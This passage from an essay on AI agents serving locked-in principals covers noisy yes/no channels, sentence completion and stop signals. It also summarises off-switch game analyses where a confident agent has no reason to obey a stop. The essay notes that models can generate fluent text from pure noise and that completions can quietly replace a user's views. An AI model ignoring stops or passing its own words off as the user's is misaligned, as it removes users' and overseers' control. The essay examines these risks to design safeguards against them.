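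By default, the models asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better.

The paper explains the decline with a bound. If a share C of the agent's actions already depends on the missing fact, the answer is worth at most 1 − C times its initial value. A slow principal makes this worse, because an agent can take dozens of actions while she answers one question. Before planning her Saturday, the agent should ask whether she wants to go out at all, and leave the question about the taxi for later. It should start nothing that depends on her answer until she answers.

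### What should hold for a slow, noisy principal

The advice to ask about goals first should still apply, since it depends on the structure of the task. The first few questions should still bring most of the benefit, and a fixed cap should still work better than an instruction to ask sparingly. Skipping questions whose answers the agent already has should help her even more than it helped the simulated customers, because each answer takes her more effort.

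The memory check needs one change. Zhang and colleagues' agents could trust any recorded reply, but one of her replies may have been received incorrectly. If the agent never repeats a question, a single error could become permanent. It should store each answer with the date, that day's channel score and whether she confirmed it, and ask again when this evidence is too weak for the decision.

The budgets of one to three questions may not carry over. A simulated shopper could give a size and a price limit in one reply, but three yes/no answers at 86.6 per cent accuracy carry at most 1.3 bits in total, which isn't enough to choose reliably among three equally likely options. The attention penalty would also mislead, because it is the same whether her answer takes nine seconds or seven minutes.

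*It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) adds that some switch systems need several presses for one selection, and that brain-computer interfaces and eye trackers demand constant attention and allow few chances to rest. The agent should therefore limit its questions by the number of physical selections they require over a whole day, including confirmations, and leave most of her selections for what she wants to say herself.

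Training on accurate replies is another weak point, because an agent that has only received correct answers may learn to act on a single yes. Li et al. and Deng et al. both leave users who sometimes answer wrongly to future work. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting the simulated user to yes and no and reversing 13 per cent of the answers. Huang et al.'s method would then give low scores to questions that aren't worth asking when the answers are this limited and unreliable.

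Finally, an agent that has used up its question budget can't always do what Zhang and colleagues' agents did and go ahead on its best guess. Questions about reserved matters should be exempt from the cap, as identity checks were in their tests.

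## Completing the principal's words without replacing them

Besides asking fewer questions, an agent can reduce the number of selections its principal has to make by completing what she starts to spell, as human helpers often do. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, had a stroke in December 1995 that left him able to communicate only by blinking his left eyelid. In *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, the memoir he dictated this way, he explains that a visitor read out the alphabet and he blinked at the letter he wanted. His speech therapist's code ordered the letters by how often they occur in French, starting with E, S, A, R. For him to spell *lunettes* (glasses), a visitor had to read out 41 letters in this order, compared with 116 in alphabetical order.

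Some visitors tried to save more time by guessing. *In the Blink of an Eye* (Mallon, 1997), a review of the memoir, quotes an example in which Bauby wanted his glasses and the visitor asked what he wanted to do with the moon (*lune*). A man in a hospital bed is far more likely to want his glasses, so the visitor should have guessed *lunettes* after "lune" and saved reading out the last 17 letters. The mistake did little harm because it was absurd. A language model would rarely make that mistake, but it makes more plausible ones, which someone who can barely correct it may let stand.

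### From letters to sentences

A language model estimates how likely each word is to follow the words before it, so it can also rank whole sentences. To complete what someone is spelling, a system has to combine this ranking with the evidence from the letters:

P(s | x, c) ∝ P(x | s) × P(s | c)

where s is a possible sentence, x is the letters that arrived and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. P(x | s) is the chance that those letters would arrive if the person meant s, and P(s | c) is the chance that the person would say s in that context. In practice, most systems give the model the letters and the context and ask it for likely sentences, which has roughly the same effect.

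Suppose the Italian woman saves effort by spelling only the first letter of each word, and her agent receives t, o, t, f. These letters fit both "turn on the fan" and "turn off the fan", so the agent can only choose based on what it expects her to want. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) gives a longer example, the initials h, w, t, g, o, a, p, which fit both "he wanted to go out and play" and "how we think governs our actual perception".

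Lacosse and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro expand such abbreviations into five suggestions each. When they also gave it the speaker's purpose and emotion and the objects in the scene, at least one suggestion had the right meaning up to 88 per cent of the time, as judged by another language model. Even in that best case, all five were wrong about one time in eight. On the opening lines of real conversations about photographs, at least one was right 73 per cent of the time, about twice as often as without context. These tests were simulations in which nobody typed anything.

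*MindChat* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested a brain-computer speller. The user looks at one of 40 flickering keys, and the software identifies it from the brain's response to the flicker. After every key, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggests five words and two sentences, based on the text so far and the dialogue. Ten people, none described as patients, each copied 16 set sentences. None had used a brain-computer interface before. With suggestions, they averaged 13.4 keystrokes and 98 seconds a sentence, compared with 35.9 keystrokes and 146 seconds in a simulation of typing without suggestions, based on each person's accuracy.

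The participants saved 63 per cent of the keystrokes but only 33 per cent of the time, because each keystroke took longer. The model needed one to two seconds to respond, and the researchers allowed three more for reading the suggestions. For someone who takes a minute to spell a letter, these few seconds hardly matter. But if she has to hear each suggestion and answer yes or no, which takes nine seconds, going through all seven takes longer than spelling another letter. The agent should therefore read her only the best one or two.

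*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, a system that expands initials into five candidate sentences. If all five are wrong, the user can spell part of a word, or select a wrong word and get alternatives with the same first letter. Someone who meant "I saw him play in the bedroom" can therefore correct "I saw him play in the backyard" without starting again. Only two patients have tested the system.

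In simulations with an ideal user, SpeakFaster saved 66 per cent of keystrokes, compared with 48 per cent for an ordinary predictive keyboard. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes wrote 29 to 60 per cent faster with it. Nineteen people who didn't use communication aids made fewer keystrokes with it on a phone but typed at about their usual speed. Completion seems to help most when typing each letter takes a lot of effort, which is also when a wrong completion is hardest to correct.

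### What it takes to say exactly what one means

Suppose the woman's sister writes to ask how the concert was. She wants to answer "lovely but too long". After she has spelled "lo", the agent suggests "Lovely, thank you". The table shows her choices, assuming that each letter takes her a minute and each yes or no takes nine seconds. It includes two yeses to confirm the message.

| What she does | Letters | Time | What her sister reads |
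|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the whole suggestion | 2 | 2 min 18 s | Lovely, thank you |
| Accepts only "lovely", then spells "too long" | 9 | 9 min 36 s | Lovely. Too long |
| Spells everything, with suggestions off | 16 | 16 min 18 s | Lovely but too long |

Few people would spend another seven minutes on a mild complaint. If she accepts the suggestion, her sister gets a pleasant and mostly true answer, and the woman may be quite content with the exchange. But the agent now has a record that she enjoyed the concert and had no complaints, and may book more three-hour concerts.

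Over time, such choices can make her recorded opinions more conventional than her real ones. Say she goes on 20 outings, fully enjoys ten and has mixed feelings about the other ten. If she accepts the stock answer for eight of the mixed ones, the record will show 18 happy outings. An agent that learns from this record will estimate that she is wholly pleased 90 per cent of the time instead of 50, and will suggest "Lovely, thank you" with more confidence.

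Counting only her real answers won't prevent this, because she chose these words while her channel was working and confirmed them twice. She agreed that the message was good enough to send, but the agent took her yes as her full opinion.

Frisch and colleagues recommend that researchers testing communication aids record when users accept a close-enough prediction and when they feel compelled to edit it. They expect users to accept longer predictions as they get tired. They also recommend testing words that are hard to predict, such as names, since a system can look fast while making unusual messages difficult to write.

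### Speed, authorship and sounding like oneself

Users of communication aids differ in how much authorship they would give up for speed. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used such aids since losing his speech at 15, studied this with colleagues in *Why So Serious?* (2025). Some users would let AI write part of a joke if that got it into the conversation in time. Others worried that the result wouldn't be authentic, or that AI might change how they saw themselves.

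*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how Weinberg then tried a personalised system himself. He logged 19,764 of his own messages over seven months, trained a language model on most of them and used it for three months. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of the 6,564 messages he wrote with it, most often for a single word. He averaged 42 words a minute when he accepted suggestions and 31 without them, though his speeds varied widely. On average he rated his control over his voice 3.9 out of 5.

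The model sometimes sounded very much like him. It mixed Spanish and English as he does, and suggested "doradito", a word young Argentines use for a nicely browned pizza crust. In a conversation about research, it suggested an ending to his sentence that he hadn't planned but that was accurate, and he accepted it. Over time he also noticed it pulling conversations towards familiar subjects and phrases. It brought up his religious background where the subject didn't belong, and people who read his screen as he typed sometimes mistook its suggestions for his words. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

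Before the model existed, he also changed what he said because he knew it would learn from his messages. He swore less, avoided dark jokes and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then removed another 269 messages with an automatic filter for offensive language. So the model learned from messages that were politer than he normally was, and could only suggest similarly polite ones.

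This is one man's experience, and he helped to build the system. He can also type on an ordinary phone keyboard, so he could ignore a bad suggestion and keep typing. At an airport he rejected all 130 suggestions. The Italian woman couldn't reject suggestions at that rate, so the same model would probably influence her words much more.

People who use communication aids care about how their voice sounds as well as the words. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 users in eight countries for *Me, Myself, and My Voice*. Most found their synthetic voice adequate for practical purposes, but a majority rated it hard to personalise. Respondents born outside the United States, and those who were non-binary or transgender, were less likely to feel that the voice suited who they were. Weinberg had refined an Argentine voice for himself, but after the supplier updated its software, the accent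 sometimes shifted mid-sentence. An agent should not change its principal's voice, or the model that completes her sentences, without asking her.

### When the helper writes the message

Weinberg could see when the model was adding something of its own, but helpers in facilitated communication couldn't tell when they were doing the same. In this method, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a disabled person who points to letters. Families began to receive fluent messages from people, many of them autistic, who had hardly communicated before. The facilitators sincerely believed they were only steadying a hand.

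Researchers checked this with a message-passing test, in which they showed the disabled person a picture that the facilitator couldn't see, then asked the pair to spell what it was. In a stricter version, each of them saw a picture without knowing what the other saw. If the pair spelled the name of a picture that only the facilitator saw, the words came from the facilitator.

Facilitated communication failed authorship tests in the 1990s. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for the international society for communication aids, concluded that facilitators write the messages. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) found 18 further papers, none of which tested authorship. It describes the people in failed tests as "unwittingly influenced" and records serious harm, including false allegations of sexual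 abuse.

Newer variants include the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate. The facilitator holds the letter board instead of the person's hand and encourages the person with words or gestures, which could still influence the choice of letters. In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) searched more than 5,800 records for controlled tests of who writes the messages and found no adequate test. They recommend that people stop using these methods until such tests show that they work.

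The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tested a mother and her minimally verbal son and found no evidence that he was communicating. A journal was due to publish the study in 2018 but never did, because the mother withdrew her consent. She thought readers could identify her.

Defenders answer that the reviewers' criteria guaranteed an empty result. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal objects that the reviewers excluded studies of eye movements, finger movements and writing style, including his own 2020 eye-tracking study. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) adds that the reviewers wrote beforehand that they expected few studies or none. It also quotes Jaswal and his co-authors, who say they know people who learned with a facilitator and now type independently. Some advocates consider message-passing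 tests unethical and say that anxiety makes people fail them. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited Jaswal's commentary, thinks that some autistic people may benefit, but calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy" if enough people take part.

A review that found no eligible studies can't show that nobody who uses these methods is communicating. But the closest earlier method failed its tests, so people who rely on the new ones should have to show that the new ones work. Eye movements are relevant evidence, but a facilitator's cues could guide a person's eyes as well as their finger. Someone who now types alone is clearly the author of those messages, but that doesn't settle who wrote the earlier ones. Anxiety about being tested is a good reason to make the test gentle and repeat it, but not to trust untested messages.

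People who spell independently are in a different position. The Transmitter's *Rapid prompting method* explains that Stephen Hawking controlled his speech device by twitching his cheek and needed no facilitator. Bauby and the Italian woman needed a partner, but the partner only read out letters, and anyone in the room could see the blink or eye movement. A partner who finishes their words can still introduce mistakes, as Bauby's visitor did.

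### Software that needs no signal

Like the facilitators, an agent that completes sentences combines a weak signal with strong expectations. If the signal is pure noise, P(x | s) is the same for every sentence, so the model will produce whichever sentence was most likely before it received the signal, and the text will be as fluent as usual.

This has happened in research on turning EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded from the scalp, directly into text. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, gave such models random noise instead of brain signals and found that they could score about as well. Many earlier evaluations had inflated the models' scores by supplying the correct preceding words for each prediction. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports the same failure on a standard set of recordings. But on a new benchmark that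 withholds the correct words, scores fell sharply when the researchers substituted noise, so some models do use the brain signal.

In *Neural Spelling*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to repair a sentence about an advanced civilisation called the Ayar, whose letters had been badly garbled. GPT-4 returned a sentence beginning "Time is the most precious thing in life". A reader who saw only that output would have had no reason to doubt it, though a newer model might have reported that it couldn't read the letters.

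### A message-passing test for the agent

To test whether it is writing its principal's messages for her, an agent has to ask about a fact that she knows and it doesn't. The true and false statements in the daily channel test can't be used for this. Rewriting them as questions and having her spell the answers wouldn't help, because a language model can fill in "Berlin" as the capital of Germany whatever she spells.

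A carer could run it as follows:

1. Prepare 20 pictures of ordinary objects, such as a lemon, a ladder and a trumpet, and don't let the agent see them or the list.
2. Turn off the agent's cameras and microphones, draw a picture at random and show it to the principal. If a partner reads letters to her, the partner must not see it either.
3. Turn the agent back on and let her tell it what she saw, with its suggestions working as usual.
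4. Give the message to someone who hasn't seen the picture, and ask them to choose the best match from the 20.
5. Do this on four different days. She passes if at least two matches are right.

An agent that invents the messages will pass about one time in 70. If each picture has an 80 per cent chance of getting through, the principal will pass 97 per cent of the time. With three letters for each picture, the four trials take her about 13 minutes in all.

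With her consent, the carer can also run the stricter version by giving the agent misleading information. For example, if a visitor brings her lemons, the carer can write in her calendar that the visitor brought tulips. If her message to her sister says the visitor brought tulips, the agent wrote that part. The carer should correct the note afterwards. The carer can also test the agent without involving her, by feeding it random selections. It should report that it can't make out a message. If it writes a sentence instead, it will probably also write sentences on days when her channel has failed.

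If she fails the picture test, someone should fix the arrangement before anyone treats its text as hers. Passing shows that she can get facts across, but not that she chose the tone or the opinions. An agent that names every picture correctly could still have added "Lovely, thank you" itself.

### Rules for drafting

The agent should keep the letters exactly as they arrived and mark which words she spelled, which she accepted from a suggestion, and which she hasn't confirmed. When it learns how she writes, it should give most weight to the words she spelled. She should decide whether friends see the marks, because constant labels could make people doubt words that are entirely hers. A doctor or lawyer acting on a message should always see the marks.

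To find out whether a message is only close to what she means, the agent can change the second confirmation. After she picks "Lovely, thank you", it asks, "Is that exactly what you mean?" If she answers no, it asks whether to send it anyway. This adds nine seconds and lets her send the short answer without the agent recording it as her full opinion. The agent can also offer "Lovely, but …" alongside the stock reply, so that she can complain with fewer letters.

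When the principal's letters fit opposite meanings, as with turning the fan on or off, the agent should ask about the word that differs. She should be able to limit suggestions to single words, turn them off, or write something the agent won't learn from. The agent should keep private details out of its suggestions when other people can see or hear them, unless she has started spelling those details herself.

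Above all, the agent should never send an unconfirmed guess as her statement. Suppose she spells "pa" and her channel then fails. If the agent writes "I am in pain" to the nurse, the nurse will think the principal said so, when she may have wanted to ask for Paolo. The agent should write in its own name: "She spelled 'pa' at 14:10 and then I lost the signal. She may be in pain, but she has not confirmed this. Please check on her."

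## Acting so that one signal can stop or undo it

While the agent is still holding a message, the principal can correct it by withholding her confirmation. Once the agent has started to act, she can only stop it or have it undo what it has done, and she may have only one unreliable signal for doing either. How much she can achieve with that signal depends largely on how the agent sets up the action beforehand.

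### The reversible part first

The Italian woman can no longer sit in her old armchair, and it stands where her carers want to put a hoist. A charity would collect it. Her agent is fairly sure she would let it go, but she has left no standing instruction about furniture, and once the charity takes the chair, nobody can get it back. The agent can instead ask a carer to move the chair to the garage and leave the charity for later. This makes room for the hoist at once, which is nearly all the benefit of giving the chair away, and anyone can reverse it.

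The agent then tells her in one line: "Your armchair is in the garage. It goes to charity on 30 June. Look down to keep it." She learns what has happened, what will happen next and how to stop it. The time between this announcement and the collection is the objection period.

The announcement should include any fact only the agent knows that bears on her choice, such as that the garage is damp. Garber and colleagues prove that if an agent can pass on everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving the decision to a rational human. In their example of the file-deleting code, the user and agent could average a payoff of at most 1.75 without communicating. If the agent could say which operating system its code was for, the user would make the right choice every time, and the average would rise to 2.

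Before each step, the agent should also record how to reverse it, including details such as who would carry the chair back or the last day a shop gives refunds. If it can't find a way to reverse the step, it should treat the step as permanent. The German man asked for a way to undo a choice after confirming it, and an agent can often provide one by holding an outgoing message for an hour or booking only what it can cancel.

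The agent can't tell from a single signal which of several actions she objects to. If four are pending, a stop should halt all four, and the agent then needs two more answers to find the one she meant. It is easier for her if the agent announces one action at a time.

Small steps help with quick actions too. If the agent raises the head of her bed by 30 degrees in one movement, she can object only afterwards. If it moves ten degrees at a time and pauses after the first and second steps, she has two chances to stop it. If 86.6 per cent of her signals arrive correctly, at least one of two stop signals will get through 98 per cent of the time. But if she wants the bed to keep rising, there is a 25 per cent chance that an error during one of the pauses will stop it.

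### One signal to stop, two to go

The agent should halt on one uncertain "stop", but it should ask for a second yes before acting on a "go" with serious consequences. This is because it can resume after a false stop as soon as she says so, but after a false go, the message has already reached her sister or the chair has left the house.

False stops do have a downside. Suppose the agent announces 20 small actions a day and she objects to one of them. The table compares halting on one signal with waiting for two in a row, assuming each signal independently has an 86.6 per cent chance of arriving correctly.

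| | Halts on one signal | Halts only on two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the unwanted action goes ahead | 13% | 25% |
| False stops a day | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Requiring two signals to stop an action is better than requiring one only if letting an unwanted action through is less than 19 times as bad as a false stop. Even turning off the wrong lamp may be more than 19 times as bad. The principal can clear up a false stop with one answer, which takes nine seconds, but spelling "lamp" to correct the mistake takes four minutes at a letter a minute, about 27 times as long.

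With these numbers, only a quarter of the stops that arrive are real. The agent should therefore halt and ask, "Shall I go on?" It shouldn't conclude that she dislikes the action or delete the rule behind it. One yes cancels one stop, so the chance that she objects returns to its original 5 per cent. A second yes brings it below 1 per cent.

The wording of that question matters if she may be asleep. On the German man's eye-movement speller, stillness meant no. If he had dozed off, an agent that had asked "Shall I go on?" would have halted, but one that had asked "Shall I stop?" would have carried on. On his implant, the choice of tone would have made little difference, since he missed 13.2 per cent of the high targets and 12.2 per cent of the low ones, according to Chaudhary and colleagues.

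Some false stops can harm her. If the agent halts the heating on a cold night, or a bed that turns her to prevent pressure sores, and her channel then fails, she may go for hours without something she needs. The agent should tell a carer at once whenever it halts something like this. Carers will learn to ignore these calls if there are too many, which is another reason to announce only actions she might want to stop.

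### How long an objection period should be

An objection period protects the principal only if she can use it. The German man produced an intelligible message on 44 of 135 session days, or about one in three. If each day is independent of the others, the chance that he produces none in n session days is

(91/135)ⁿ

which falls below 5 per cent when n is 8. To have a 95 per cent chance of hearing a spelled objection from him, an agent would therefore have to wait eight session days. The researchers visited about every two weeks, for three or four days at a time. Eight session days would take between two and a half and six weeks, depending on the length of the visits and when the agent made its announcement. A month is a fair estimate.

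The independence assumption is doubtful, because illness or an equipment fault can spoil several days in a row. In the extreme case, every day of a visit is good or every day is bad, so eight session days over two visits would give him only two independent chances. The table shows what the agent could conclude from silence in each case, if visits lasted four days and it initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that he objected.

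| Session days of silence | Chance he objects, if days are independent | Chance he objects, if whole visits are good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 5% | 14% |
| 8 | 1% | 10% |

Silence after one day shows little in either case. If whole visits are good or bad, the agent would need eight visits, over more than three months, to have a 95 per cent chance of hearing an objection.

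Even these figures hold only if he would object whenever he could. On his good days he spelled 131 characters on average, in about two hours. Someone with so few letters may prefer to use them for his son rather than to object to losing an armchair he would like to keep.

The agent could reduce the wait from a month to a single visit by asking him one closed question each session day, such as "Keep the armchair?", which he can answer without spelling. He passed the practice test on 107 of 135 days. If 86.6 per cent of his answers arrived correctly on those days, three session days would give a 97 per cent chance that at least one objection got through. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, since his control often faded after practice.

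The agent should count an objection period in session days rather than calendar days. Over about 15 weeks, the German man had three stays in hospital, one of them 25 days long, with no sessions. A one-month objection period could have passed without any chance for him to object. A day should count only if the person passed the channel test and heard the announcement again. If the deadline comes before enough session days have passed, the agent should take the reversible step and leave the rest. No amount of silence should authorise anything on the list of reserved matters.

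### Brain responses to mistakes

All the stops described so far require effort, but a correction read from brain activity might not. When people see a machine do something wrong, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it.

Ferrez and Millán (2008), in *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction*, had five healthy volunteers steer a simulated robot through an interface that sometimes did not follow their commands. Their software detected 79.2 per cent of the errors and raised a false alarm after 16.5 per cent of the correct moves. In Chavarriaga and Millán's *Learning From EEG Error-Related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2010), people only watched a computer make decisions, which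 is closer to the situation of a user whose agent acts by itself. The software detected 75.8 per cent of the wrong decisions and raised a false alarm after 36.8 per cent of the right ones. The brain responses stayed stable for between 50 and more than 600 days, so a user might rarely need to recalibrate the detector.

If the woman objects to one of the agent's 20 daily actions, the first set of rates would produce about three false alarms a day, and one alarm in five would be real. The second set would produce seven false alarms, and only one alarm in ten would be real. That is accurate enough for the agent to pause and ask whether something is wrong, but not to reverse an action or learn what she likes.

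Most of this evidence comes from healthy people. Spüler, Bensch and colleagues reported in 2012 that error-related potentials also improved a P300 speller for people with severe motor impairment. But someone who is completely locked in may not produce a usable response. She would also have to notice the mistake as it happens. She can see a light go off, but she sees nothing when a wrong message goes to her sister. A pleasant surprise might also set off the detector, so a detected response wouldn't necessarily mean she disapproves.

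An automatic error signal is attractive because checking an agent is tiring. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the objection that language models turn users of brain-computer interfaces into supervisors, who must watch for plausible errors and correct them over several exchanges through a narrow channel. The paper replies that agents can state how confident they are, ask when the input is ambiguous, and learn from corrections. The first two remedies give the user more to listen to or answer, and the third needs corrections that she can hardly make. An automatic error signal would avoid these demands.

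However, she can't withhold an automatic signal. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control*, Zander and colleagues (2016) steered a cursor towards a target using brain responses that participants didn't know they were giving. A detector that runs all day could similarly record how the woman reacts to her brother's jokes or a carer's touch. Chen and colleagues list such threats to privacy and autonomy among the main objections to connecting agents to brain signals, and propose protecting neural data by law and keeping it on the user's own device.

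The agent should therefore ask separately for her consent to the detector, on a day when her channel works, and explain that it would read reactions she can't control. She should be able to switch it off with one signal, and it should be off when visitors come unless she says otherwise. The agent should use the detector only to pause its own actions, delete the recordings soon afterwards, and never treat a missing error response as agreement.

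### Why an agent would accept being stopped

So far the agent has been willing to stop. An agent that cares only about finishing its task would have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, because it can't finish once it is off. In the off-switch game, the robot lets a human stop it because it wants what is best for her, and a well-judged stop saves it from a mistake. If she always judges correctly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the advantage of letting her decide as

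Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

where U is the value of the action to her and doing nothing is worth 0. The first amount is the good the robot would give up by never acting. The second is the harm it would do by always acting.

An agent is about to invite the woman's sister to lunch and is 80 per cent sure the woman wants this. A lunch she wants would be worth 10, and one she doesn't want would be worth −20. Sending the message regardless has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she can stop the message, and would do so if she didn't want the lunch, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Letting her stop it is therefore worth 4 more. If the agent were certain that she wanted the lunch, there would be no expected loss to avoid, so it would gain nothing by letting her stop the message.

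A stop is only worth something if it depends on what she wants. If lightning could hit the switch at any moment, being switched off would tell the robot nothing about whether its action was bad. An unreliable channel makes her stops partly like lightning. Let p be the chance that her signal arrives correctly, q the agent's confidence that she wants the action, G the gain if she does and L the loss if she doesn't. Letting her decide is then better than acting regardless only if

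p > Gq / (Gq + L(1 − q))

For the lunch, this gives the following thresholds.

| How sure the agent is | Accuracy her signals need |
|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% |

At 86.6 per cent accuracy, an agent that is 90 per cent sure has a reason to obey the principal's stop signal, but one that is 95 per cent sure does not.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled faulty judgement rather than faulty equipment. They assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake, so a stop in a serious matter would usually be right. The woman does not get this protection, because a faulty channel is as likely to lose a stop that would prevent a disaster as one about a lamp.

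In later versions of the game, the robot's deference still depends on its uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first signals her preferences, and the robot estimates from these signals what she wants. When she reasons imperfectly, the robot will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper concludes that designers shouldn't use learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

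*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains the limits of making an agent doubt itself more. A robot that is too uncertain will keep handing decisions back and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that adding doubt to make it defer reduced its usefulness more when it had many actions to choose from, as an agent that runs a household does.

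### A stop rule that the agent doesn't weigh

Under this calculation, the woman's stop signal therefore works only when the agent is in doubt. She can't see how confident the agent is, so she never knows whether her signal will work. If the agent is confident but wrong, the signal fails when she needs it most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

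Garber and colleagues prove that an agent which knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. This result doesn't justify ignoring her stops, because even an agent with cameras, sensors and 20 years of her letters can't observe what she wants now, which is what her stop is meant to tell it.

For these reasons, the agent should obey a stop without first working out whether obeying is worthwhile. It should halt whatever it is doing for her at any signal that could be a stop, then ask whether to go on. In the lunch example, an agent that is 95 per cent sure, and is right that often, would get 8.5 points by acting regardless of her signals and about 0.4 points less by obeying them at 86.6 per cent accuracy. If it were actually right only 80 per cent of the time, obeying would gain 2.4 points. The rule therefore raises the average score if the agent is that overconfident more than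 about one time in seven, and the threshold is lower if she can correct a false stop by saying yes.

When she signals a stop, the agent has to go to the nearest safe state. If the hoist is holding her in the air, the agent should lower her slowly and call a carer. The stop signal should not be connected to the ventilator. She and her carers should agree on these exceptions in advance and write them down, so that the agent can't add to them when a stop is inconvenient.

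A channel can also get stuck on "stop". If the agent receives three stops in a row and she asks it to carry on after each one, it should test the channel and have someone check the equipment. If the test fails, the agent should fall back on her standing instructions and the carers' routine, with a person in charge of both. It shouldn't ignore her stops on its own authority.

### When no answer comes

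Stopping doesn't help when the agent has to act to prevent harm. Suppose a pipe bursts above the woman's bedroom one night, when her channel has failed and she has left no rule about plumbing. The common law has a doctrine for similar situations called agency of necessity. It developed partly from cases about ships' masters, who might have to sell a spoiling cargo in a foreign port when they couldn't reach its owner. The doctrine allows someone to act for another person without permission if there is a real necessity, there is no practical way to communicate with that person, and the act is in good faith and in that person's interests.

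English courts have applied these conditions strictly. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company sold a delayed shipment of tomatoes locally because they were going bad. It lost the case because it could have contacted the owner first. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), London fur dealers held skins for a buyer in Bucharest, whom they couldn't reach during the German occupation, and sold them to others. They lost because the skins would have kept in storage and the dealers had not acted in good faith.

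The woman's agent is more likely to make the railway's mistake. Asking her is slow and unreliable but still possible, and a matter that can wait until tomorrow isn't a necessity. The armchair in the garage can wait, like the skins in storage. The burst pipe is different, because the ceiling may come down before she can answer. The agent should wake the carer on duty and, if nobody with authority over the house answers, call a plumber only to shut off the water and make the pipe safe, not to install a new bathroom.

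The principal's known wishes still count in an emergency. In *Re F* (1990), a case about treating a woman who couldn't consent, Lord Goff said that necessity doesn't justify intervening against the known wishes of someone able to form them rationally. If the principal has said that her brother may not have her keys, the agent should find someone else to let the plumber in. The necessity ends as soon as her channel works again. The agent should then tell her what it did and what it spent, and ask her about any remaining repairs.

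The doctrine covers people and companies, so it applies to an AI agent only by analogy. Whoever runs the agent would have to answer for what it did. In a medical emergency, the agent should only call doctors and give them her advance directive, because doctors have their own law for treating patients who can't consent.

### What developers ask of their models

An agent of this kind would probably run on a general-purpose model whose developer has already given it rules about stopping. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight, which includes people's ability to pause them or shut them down. A model may say that it disagrees with a request to stop, but it shouldn't resist. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question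 while it works on other things, or make its choices clear and reversible. It says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

OpenAI's Model Spec, extended in September 2025 to cover agents, relies more on a scope that the user and model agree on in advance. The scope states what the model may pursue, what side effects and spending are acceptable, and when the model must pause for approval. Every scope also has a shutdown timer, a time or condition at which the model must stop unless someone renews the scope. When the model has to stop, it should pause or reverse what it was doing as cleanly as it can and report the current state.

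Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page document meant to guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that it forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes a clause against using deception, collusion or any other means to escape control by authorised people or systems. Those people or systems must remain able to direct, change or switch off the model. Syzov also reports that the code takes priority over individual users' preferences.

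Under all three documents, a model should let people stop it, and none makes this conditional on the model predicting a good result from stopping. That supports keeping the stop rule separate from the agent's calculation of outcomes. But such a rule protects the woman only if the system recognises her signal as a stop. Her downward look is 87 per cent reliable and doesn't resemble a typed command, and under Microsoft's clause the "authorised people" could be the hospital or relatives who set up the device. Whoever installs her agent should name her as someone entitled to stop it and specify which signals count.

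OpenAI's shutdown timer would also need adjusting. It protects most users from an agent they have forgotten about. But if the woman's channel fails the week her scope expires, she can't renew it, and the agent would stop turning on the air conditioning, even during a heatwave. While she can still answer, she should choose a carer who may renew the scope for the heating, the bed and the air conditioning, and say whether the agent's permission to send messages in her name should lapse.

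## Judging the agent when the principal rarely complains

The Italian woman's agent takes 20 small actions a day for her, or about 600 a month. If she complains about two of them, that shows very little about how well the agent is doing, because she can barely correct it, though it would be an excellent record for an ordinary product.

Say she learns of half the agent's mistakes, thinks half of those are worth a complaint, and gets a complaint through one time in five. She then reports one mistake in twenty. The best estimate of the number of mistakes is

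M = k / r

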